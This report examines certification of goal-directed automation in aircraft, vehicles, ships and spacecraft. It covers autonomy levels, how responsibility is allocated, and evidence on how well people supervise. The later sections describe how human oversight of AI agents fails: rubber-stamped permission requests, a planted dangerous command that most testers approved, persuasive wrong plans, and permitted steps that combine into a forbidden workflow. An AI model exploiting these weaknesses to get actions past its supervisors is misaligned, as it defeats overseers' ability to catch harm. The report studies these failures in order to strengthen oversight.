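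*Space segment operability* (2025) already sets rules for dividing tasks between uncrewed spacecraft and their controllers on the ground. It is a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which space agencies and industry maintain common standards. Each subsystem has predefined modes, and controllers must be able to put it into any of them with a single command. The spacecraft must block forbidden changes of mode. Any reconfiguration on board must end in a known state that controllers can observe, and its maximum duration must be deterministic. Controllers can force a forbidden change only in exceptional circumstances, such as shutting down a spacecraft at the end of its life, and they give up the safety requirements when they do.

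Restricting the modes can force the pilot to take over more than they want. If the trim malfunctions during a full descent, the pilot may want to take over only the trim, but the table has no mode for that. The pilot then has to take over attitude and flaps too, at a bad time for extra work. A virtual co-pilot with three modes, a number I chose arbitrarily, also loses some of the flexibility that separated 2B from 2A.

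For a first approval, the tradeoff still looks worthwhile because only the set of patterns for dividing tasks is fixed, and the pilot and the system can keep deciding when to switch between them.

Counting patterns also leaves out what the system does with its tasks. In full descent, the system has all five controls. If it takes ten actions, each on one control, there are 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly ten million, even ignoring how far each control moves. Unlike a script, a goal-directed system doesn't fix the sequence in advance. Restricting the modes doesn't change the number of possible sequences.

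### What other scales measure

The best-known scale predates all of these rules. Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for undersea machines under remote control. The version that Parasuraman and colleagues used has ten levels, which describe how decisions are divided between the person and the computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman and colleagues added that a machine can have a different level for each of the four functions, so it might gather information by itself and leave every decision to the pilot. EASA kept the four functions but uses one overall label instead of a separate level for each.

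*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues against placing human control and automation on a single scale, because more automation need not mean less human control. Over Colorado, Autoland flew the whole approach while two pilots sat ready to take over, so automation and human control were both high. The paper also cites a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board found levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

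For road vehicles, the usual scale is J3016, from the engineering society SAE, which grades who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary help. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in limited conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At Level 4 the car doesn't need a driver to take over, and at Level 5 it can also drive wherever a person could. Level 4 applies only within a declared operating domain, though *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes it as driving without supervision under all conditions. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4, and *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) sensibly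 treats the operating domain as a separate dimension of autonomy.

J3016 barely covers goals, because its definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), autonomy includes choosing among possible goals and planning how to achieve them. A Level 5 car might choose no goals and plan only a route to the address it is given.

The ECSS scale comes closest to grading what this kind of system does. Distance gives spacecraft a reason to work alone: ECSS notes that a deep-space mission typically has to continue normal operations without ground contact for ten days, plus the longest period when the Sun blocks communication. It grades the execution of a mission as follows:

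| Level | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| E1 | Operates mainly under real-time control from the ground |
| E2 | Carries out operations that people on the ground planned and stored on board |
| E3 | Adapts to events, using procedures stored on board |
| E4 | Replans the mission to meet goals |

Moving from E3 to E4 roughly means replacing scripted responses with planning towards a goal. If its camera gets too hot, an E3 spacecraft runs a stored procedure, whereas an E4 spacecraft might photograph a different target first and return when the camera has cooled. ECSS refers to detailed requirements for on-board schedules, control procedures and automatic responses to events, which belong to E2 and E3, but to none for replanning. Its general rules still apply, including one that lets the ground switch each autonomous function on or off, but it offers little guidance on how to show that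 a replanner chooses well.

### Same level, different freedom

In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) reviewed autonomy scales for fields including cars, aircraft, drones, surgery, factories and spacecraft. They found that all the scales track a gradual move from dependence on people to independence, but none explicitly includes the complexity of the system, its surroundings or its goals. Their own six levels for spacecraft also leave complexity to later work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise grades software agents by the user's role.

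This supports a serious objection to using levels in certification: they describe supervision but give little information about how freely a system interprets its goal. We can test this objection with two imaginary drones that carry blood from a regional bank to four clinics. Both use a neural network to recognise obstacles, so both need an AI level. If either drone leaves its air corridor or runs low on battery, a remote operator gets an alert and can order it to land.

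A dispatcher tells the courier drone which clinic to fly to. The drone follows an approved route, with a fixed list of landing places in case of trouble. The stock drone has a broader instruction, to make sure no clinic runs out of blood today. It decides which clinic to visit, how much to carry and when to leave.

By EASA's definitions, both drones are Level 3A. They decide and act automatically, and the operator's authority is limited to stepping in after an alert. Their freedom is very different:

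| Authority to | Courier drone | Stock drone |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a task | Drone | Drone |
| Break a task into smaller ones | Designers, in advance | Drone |
| Start a task | Dispatcher | Drone |
| Change who does what | Operator | Operator |
| Settle what the goal means | Dispatcher | Drone |

The first four rows come from *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which presents them as a complete description of an actor's independence. The drone example suggests that something is missing, so this report adds a fifth row. In that example, someone must decide whether a clinic with one unit left has run out, and whether a clinic that expects surgery at noon already counts as short.

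Suppose the bank has six units left. The stock drone takes them all to the clinic with the lowest stock, and another clinic, which looked well supplied, runs out during an operation. The drone stays in its corridor with plenty of battery, so the operator gets no alert and sees no reason to use the override. This supervision would catch most of the courier drone's serious errors, but it misses the stock drone's worst decision, which was where to send the units.

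The level is only one product of EASA's method. The applicant must also declare the goals, the high-level tasks, the allocation scheme and the operating domain. These declarations would be quite different for the two drones, and a competent safety assessment of the stock drone would cover shortages. EASA also says that it based the levels on the uses industry expected and the stages in which companies planned to introduce them, so it never offered them as a measure of freedom. But the level, together with the assurance level, determines which of EASA's objectives apply and how strictly. If the two drones had the same assurance level, they would start with the same list of objectives, and the assessor would have to notice that one of them needs much more evidence about its choices.

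Closer supervision reduces the problem but does not remove it. At Level 2A a person can check each decision, which works well when there are few decisions and the alternatives are visible. Even at Level 1B, where the person makes every decision, EASA allows the system to show only some of the options. One diversion aid might list every airport in range with its runway length, while another shows only the three it ranks best for the passengers. The pilot has full authority in both cases, but with the second aid may never consider an airport it left out.

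Some researchers already separate the two properties. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has one set of levels for the degree of supervision and another for autonomy as a capability. It also quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves autonomy for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal". That definition is too strict to help here, because the stock drone only had to interpret its goal and never modified it.

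A simpler remedy would be to have applicants submit the five rows of the table along with the AI level. The rows would show that the courier drone holds one of the five authorities and the stock drone holds four. An assessor would then know from the first page to ask how the stock drone weighs one clinic's needs against another's.

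## Assigning responsibility for what the system decides

The stock drone left a clinic without blood during an operation, and its remote operator never got an alert. Responsibility is the duty, in law or under a standard, to answer for that shortage, whoever or whatever took the decision. A drone can't hold this duty because it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose, and the threat of court action can't deter it. EASA's flight-profile example blurs the point a little by saying that the AI system "takes responsibility for the speed". The system has the task, and perhaps the authority, but a person or a company must answer for the result.

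Responsibility is easier to trace when a system follows a script than when it acts on goals. Somebody at Garmin wrote Autoland's false message about the pilots, but a goal-directed system can do harm through a choice that no person made or reviewed.

Imagine a transport company that runs small aircraft, driverless shuttle buses and a ferry, all with the same route planner from an outside supplier. The company has set the planner only to minimise delay. One windy day, the planner finds a route that saves eleven minutes but is much rougher. It might take the aircraft between two storm cells, the shuttle down a street full of speed humps, or the ferry across a heavy swell. Any of these routes would be legal. An elderly passenger who has just stood up falls and breaks a hip. Nobody at the company or the supplier chose the route or set the planner to account for standing passengers.

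The law has at least four ways of deciding who answers for the hip.

### The supervising person

Under EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2, the user of the system keeps the responsibility. At Level 2 the system may make some decisions, but the user has full oversight and "consistently remains accountable for the operations". The second issue of the concept paper treats accountability at both levels as unchanged from current practice.

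Current practice assigns much of the responsibility to the pilot. The King Air's operator cited section 91.3(a) of the American regulations for the pilots' authority, and the same section makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft. European rules make the commander responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

At Level 2, the pilot is responsible for flying between the storm cells and risks discipline, loss of their licence and, rarely, prosecution. That seems fair if the weather radar showed the storms and the pilot had several minutes to refuse the route, but less fair if the planner displayed only a line on a map and a new arrival time. Separately, the Montreal Convention generally makes the airline compensate passengers on international flights for injuries from accidents on board, up to a limit, without proof of fault.

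EASA left Level 3 open in the second issue, noting that giving the system full authority would require specific thought about accountability. The proposed third issue allows either a remote person or an independent system to monitor at Level 3, and according to mefby both are meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. But a monitoring system cannot be held responsible for a broken hip, any more than the planner can. EASA's paper for the aviation directors' conference in September 2026 still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for authorities to raise with applicants.

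EASA can't settle all of this alone. The second issue covers auditability and risk management, but EASA considers other parts of accountability outside its remit. It may also feel little urgency. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez said EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

### A named company

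Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility for the driving away from the person in the car. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test therefore does not count the kind of supervision that EASA's Level 2 depends on.

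Each approved vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is likely to be the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. If the vehicle needs someone in a position to take over, that person is the user-in-charge. Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives itself. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance, and it can end if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. For journeys with no user-in-charge, section 12 provides for a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way.

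The regulator can fine the companies, order them to put things right, or suspend an authorisation. It is also a crime for them to withhold or falsify certain safety information. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

In the shuttle's case, the regulator could ask the authorised entity why the vehicle took speed humps so fast while a passenger was standing, because speed is plainly part of driving. It is less clear who is responsible for the choice of street. The test concerns how the vehicle travels, and one broken hip does not show that it falls below an acceptable standard. The licensed operator watches for problems, but may not see a legal street with humps as one. Immunity would make no difference even if the shuttle had a user-in-charge, since nobody committed a driving offence.

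The passenger should still be paid fairly quickly, without waiting for the companies to settle which of them was responsible for choosing the street. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured in an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Provider, deployer and manufacturer

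The EU AI Act divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

The Act leaves most requirements for aircraft, road vehicles and ships to those sectors' own laws, so a better test is a city that uses the same planner in its traffic control room to direct buses. If the planner counts as a safety component in managing road traffic, the Act lists this use as high-risk. The provider must then manage the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, write instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The city must follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk. Article 26 also requires the city to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training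 and authority".

After a passenger falls on a bus, the city and the provider can blame each other. The city set the goal, and the provider built a planner that followed the goal literally. Both may have done everything the Act required. Even if one of them did not, the penalties go to the state, because the Act has no scheme for compensating injured people.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. By October 2026, incidents involving AI agents had revived calls for a liability law, including calls for it to cover harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

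Under the revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

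This rule fits the planner best. One recital in the preamble covers almost exactly this kind of product. It provides that a manufacturer that designs something able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The supplier would probably argue that the planner did what the customer asked. But courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a customer could hardly give a transport planner a more foreseeable instruction than to minimise delay.

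The passenger still has to prove the defect and its link to her injury. A court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The supplier may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence might work for a very strange failure, but it would be weak here because bus companies have long known that some passengers stand.

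### The master ashore

Shipping keeps the traditional role of ship's master but allows the master to work away from the ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory version that would take effect in 2032. The voluntary code would serve only as guidance for the countries that register ships.

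In preparing the code, IMO's joint working group took the position that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master might not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else is aboard, but should have the "means to intervene when necessary". SOLAS, the general convention on safety at sea, already forbids an owner or charterer to prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea.

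A master in an office ashore is therefore responsible for the ferry's route across the swell. Requiring that the master have a means to intervene is better than assigning responsibility by title alone. However, the master also needs a reason to intervene. Someone on the bridge would have felt the deck moving, but the master ashore gets no alarm because the ferry is within its wave limits and ahead of schedule.

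### Responsibility without control

The pilot and the master raise the same objection, that making people responsible for an outcome they lack the time, information or means to change affects only who gets the blame. The World Economic Forum article that separates the ability to decide from the right to decide makes this point about air taxis, whose remote operators may be formally responsible for choices the aircraft make in seconds.

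As early as 1985, David Woods warned in *Cognitive Technologies* that decision aids that present a finished answer put the user in a double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome, but the machine has in effect made the decision. The user can accept the answer on trust or redo the whole analysis, and a busy person will rarely redo it.

In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett published research that made the mismatch between authority and responsibility part of how engineers evaluate a division of work. They use "authority" for who carries out a function and "responsibility" for who is accountable for its outcome. If the automation has the authority and a person has the responsibility, the person must monitor the automation. Designers may leave out the work of monitoring when they count how much work the automation saves.

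The ferry master's case illustrates how large that omission might be. Suppose one master ashore oversees six ferries, each ferry's planner revises its route every ten minutes, and a proper check of the forecast, chart and passenger load takes four minutes. The master is responsible for all 36 decisions the planners make each hour but can properly check only 15 of them, or about 42%, even without breaks.

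When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was still open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had relied on the light.

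Not every operator who takes the blame is a crumple zone. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had some control and failed to use it. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and an attentive driver might well have stopped, since the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The case still resembles Elish's pattern, because Uber had more control than the driver and faced no charge. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

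### Why keep a named person?

The best argument for holding a named person responsible is that they have reasons to act that several companies sharing responsibility lack. A pilot who will answer for injuries from turbulence has reason to question the planner's routes, report its faults and refuse to fly with it if nobody fixes them. Investigators can also interview someone who knows the flight. If only companies were responsible, the supplier could blame the instruction, the transport company could blame the software, and the passenger might wait years for a result.

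The argument about remedies is the weaker of the two. Few pilots could pay for a lifetime of care, and the passengers in these examples would do better to seek payment from an airline, an insurer or a manufacturer, which they can do without blaming the pilot.

The argument about incentives is stronger than critics of nominal responsibility sometimes allow, because people can also exercise control before an emergency. A pilot with five seconds to assess a route can't meaningfully approve it, but had weeks to notice that the planner tends to choose routes through storms, and could have refused to use it before departure. It may be reasonable to hold the pilot responsible for accepting the planner, at least if the pilot could have refused without losing the job, but not for each choice the planner makes.

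Blame can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If someone gets hurt after a pilot overrules the planner, the pilot has to explain why, whereas a pilot who followed the planner can point to it as part of the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from ECA and IFALPA dated December 2025, warns that sharing decisions with AI could lead people to act to offload liability instead of seeking the best outcome.

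### The pilots' position

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, would keep authority and responsibility together by leaving both with the pilot. ECA told Halldale that people "must remain the sole decision-making authority", and that they should always oversee the whole operation and answer for the outcome. It cautioned against rules that might seem to grant AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. This position would exclude Level 3 and, read strictly, much of Level 2.

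ECA and IFALPA say this would require an AI system in the cockpit to present options and never a fixed outcome, explain how it selected them, and state how confident it is in each. The pilot would choose an option, or none, and start any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. Afterwards, an investigator must be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed the pilot at each moment. Under these rules, the planner would offer both the smooth route and the fast one, and a pilot who chose the fast route would know that it went through storms.

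The associations accept responsibility on the condition that people who remain accountable have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. In *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (2025), the European Cockpit Association describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport and complains that pilots sometimes take the blame for failures in the broader system, which can make them less decisive. Its examples of automation that sidelined pilots include the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing had not described that software in the pilots' manual before the first crash, so crews were legally in command of an aircraft with a powerful function they did not know about.

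Concern about accountability extends beyond pilots' associations, which have an obvious interest in keeping pilots in charge. EASA surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7. Two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, and accountability was among their main concerns.

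The rule against fixed outcomes goes too far for decisions that must be made in seconds. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that gives the pilot a single instruction to climb or descend. European rules require the pilot to obey it at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. That system is conventional software, but a menu of options would be just as useless if the software had learned its behaviour from data. The rule also cannot help when every pilot is unconscious, and a list of options gives real control only if it includes the good ones.

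### The case for moving responsibility

If pilots can't keep making the decisions, the alternative is to hold responsible whoever shaped them. The World Economic Forum article argues that a system's way of deciding reflects the choices of developers, manufacturers, operators and regulators, and that accountability should extend to all of them instead of stopping with the pilot. The supplier can also help prevent the next accident by adding a turbulence limit to the planner, which protects every aircraft that uses it and not just the one flown by a pilot who has learned to distrust the planner near storms.

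Fairness supports the same conclusion. The British Act gives the user-in-charge immunity because it allows that person to stop watching the road, and it would be odd to prosecute someone for doing what the Act allows. The operator of a goal-directed planner is in a similar position, because they buy it to avoid working out each route.

A company can still spread responsibility internally until nobody has it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to prevent this for providers of models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing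 power. This applies the pilots' condition inside a company, that nobody should have to answer for a risk without the means to manage it.

The two positions conflict less once responsibility attaches to particular decisions and not to the whole journey. For the rough route, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Who took it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the planner only to minimise delay | Transport company | Transport company |
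| Giving the planner no default concern for standing passengers | Supplier | Supplier |
| Picking the rough route | Planner | Supplier, unless the company ignored a clear warning or limit |
| Letting the route stand | Pilot or master | Pilot or master, if they had the forecast, the time and a working override |
| Accepting the planner for passenger service | Authority | Authority, through public review of its approval |

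The third row will cause the most argument. Suppliers will object that they can't foresee every instruction, and some will respond by selling less capable planners. But the supplier chose to sell a product that fills in whatever the customer leaves out, and it knows best how the product does so. Holding the supplier responsible by default gives it a reason to ask the customer about standing passengers before the first journey.

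An authority can check the fourth row before approval by asking what the screen will show, how long the person will have and what happens when they press the button. If the ferry master needs four minutes to check a route but will get only 100 seconds, the applicant should either put another name in that row or assign the master two ferries instead of six.

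## Showing that people can do the part left to them

The ferry master who needs four minutes to check a route and gets 100 seconds clearly cannot check it in time. Most safety arguments that depend on a supervisor are harder to judge. The applicant assumes that a pilot, driver or clerk will notice the system's errors and correct them, and cites an override button as evidence. The button shows only that the person can act. If the argument depends on people catching errors, the applicant should have to show how often and how quickly they do so, as it would for a sensor with the same job.

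### Four steps and a deadline

To correct an error, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time condition for supervision is:

*notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm*

The time until harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when an action can still prevent the harm. In a car, that last moment comes well before the crash because braking takes time.

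Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h, about 33 metres per second, while the person behind the wheel reads. Its sensors detect a stopped lorry 250 metres ahead, and it sounds an alarm and hands over control. Braking hard at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 69 metres. That leaves 181 metres, or 5.4 seconds, for the driver to start braking.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds stops about 90 metres short of the lorry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers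 who had been watching the road. For those who had been reading it was 6.1 seconds, which would mean hitting the lorry at nearly 70 km/h. The slowest driver took about 26 seconds.

The 6.1 seconds is probably too long here, because Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent. But a safety argument has to cover slow drivers as well as average ones.

These studies also time the driver's first response, which can come before the driver understands the situation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting between one and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their memory of the cars' positions stopped improving with clips of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver can brake behind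 a lorry without knowing much else, but swerving safely into the next lane requires knowing how fast the car behind is approaching, and 5.4 seconds is much too short to judge that. The applicant must therefore state which action it expects from the driver.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on the driver much less. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, and it must deal with an imminent collision itself.

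### Errors that raise no alarm

In the lorry example, the alarm detected the problem. People do worse when the automation misses it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Students with a computer aid that was usually right missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while those with only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. This tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of other available evidence is called automation bias.

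Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

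### Approving without examining

Some of the largest recent measurements of how people supervise AI come from software agents, because each approval leaves a record. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

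Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding exercise, the vendor running the study replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

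Suppose a system makes one dangerous choice in every 1,000 trips. An applicant who assumes the supervisor catches 90% of these choices would claim one uncaught dangerous choice in every 10,000 trips. At the testers' rate, there would be about one in every 1,160 trips.

This result should be read with care because Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check, and the testers were working in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have hurt them. People may take more care with their own work. But evidence from ordinary use is also discouraging. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review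 contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests show only a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a plan or a before-and-after comparison of a file, come with rarer kinds of approval.

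Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing what agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust. A certification authority should be just as cautious if an applicant offers a million approved actions as evidence that its system works well.

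Experienced users may supervise agents differently. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from about 5% to 9%. Letting an agent run and stopping it when something looks wrong could be a better use of attention than approving every step, provided someone is watching. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards, which is too late to prevent harm caused by the first mistake.

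### Judging an unfamiliar plan

The pilots over Colorado could compare Autoland's actions with a known procedure. If Autoland had turned away from its selected airport without announcing a change, that would have been a clear sign of a fault. A goal-directed system might turn away from the nearest runway because it has misjudged the fuel, or because it is heading for a hospital that can treat a passenger's stroke. The turn looks the same in both cases, so the pilot has to check the fuel, the weather, the passenger's condition and the alternatives to tell which it is. This takes longer than comparing the system's actions with a procedure, and the aircraft has no extra fuel to allow for the delay.

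The supervisor may also check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but oversight failed because they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. An applicant therefore can't use a survey of supervisors' confidence in place of a measurement of how well they detect defects.

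Checking actions one at a time can also fail because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, an agent might have permission to read customer records and to send email, and a user could reasonably approve each step without noticing that together they leak the records.

Reviewing a whole plan seems better than approving each action, and people do seem to take plans more seriously. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste, though, and a wrong plan can be persuasive. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out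 step by step. Involving people in both stages helped repair faulty plans and execution errors, but it did not align their trust with whether the outcome was right. The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled them. In some tasks, involving the user made the plan worse.

Approving a plan also protects the user only if the agent follows it. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. They also tended to defer to agents on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go". This complicates certification because a main reason to use a goal-directed system is to handle situations nobody planned for, and supervisors are probably least reliable then.

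### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
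- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but it sets no minimum detection rate or response time. A provider might therefore try to comply with a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. That should not be enough, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and it would be hard to call a supervisor who misses 86% of dangerous commands effective.

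The article applies only indirectly to aircraft, because Article 108 requires aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

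The second issue of EASA's concept paper has a chapter of human-factors guidance on teamwork between people and AI, interface design, and handling errors and failures. It also covers operational explainability, which the paper describes as giving the user the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. Engineers and accident investigators need a deeper technical account, which EASA calls development explainability. A pilot whose aircraft turns away from the nearest runway might need to know only that the system has detected a possible stroke, that the chosen airport is forty minutes away, and that there is fuel for seventy. Reading a full record of the system's reasoning would take up time the pilot needs for checking.

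A good explanation helps people understand faster, but it can also persuade them that they understand when they don't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies and reports that participants missed small but consequential errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps. According to a review of such research in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. An applicant should therefore test an explanation by planting wrong plans and counting how many more of them users catch with the explanation than without it.

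Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and managers can see how many each screener finds. A similar test for people supervising a goal-directed system should plant errors, including plausible plans that serve the wrong goal, late in a shift as well as at the start.

EASA comes close to asking for this in its paper for the aviation directors' conference. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. That exemption makes sense only if the verification works. If a tired employee approves outputs without checking them, the organisation is relying on an unqualified tool whose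 outputs nobody has verified.

### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's 2026 draft offers two ways for Level 3 systems to satisfy Article 14. Under remote oversight, as mefby explains, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a person monitoring the system.

Remote oversight fits the article fairly well, since a natural person can still intervene. The evidence has to cover the alerts as well as the operator. The applicant needs to know how often the system fails to detect that it has a problem, and how long an operator takes to understand a flight they have not been following. Operators may also miss events that trigger no alert, as students did in the study by Skitka and colleagues.

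Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because it gives software a job that the article assigns to natural persons. A defender could reply that the article lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and that people can oversee the monitoring software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes such a role in air traffic control, where experienced controllers continually test the AI's performance, look for common errors across sectors and decide when to use it. They work over days or weeks, so they can meet a time condition that they could never meet when overseeing a single decision.

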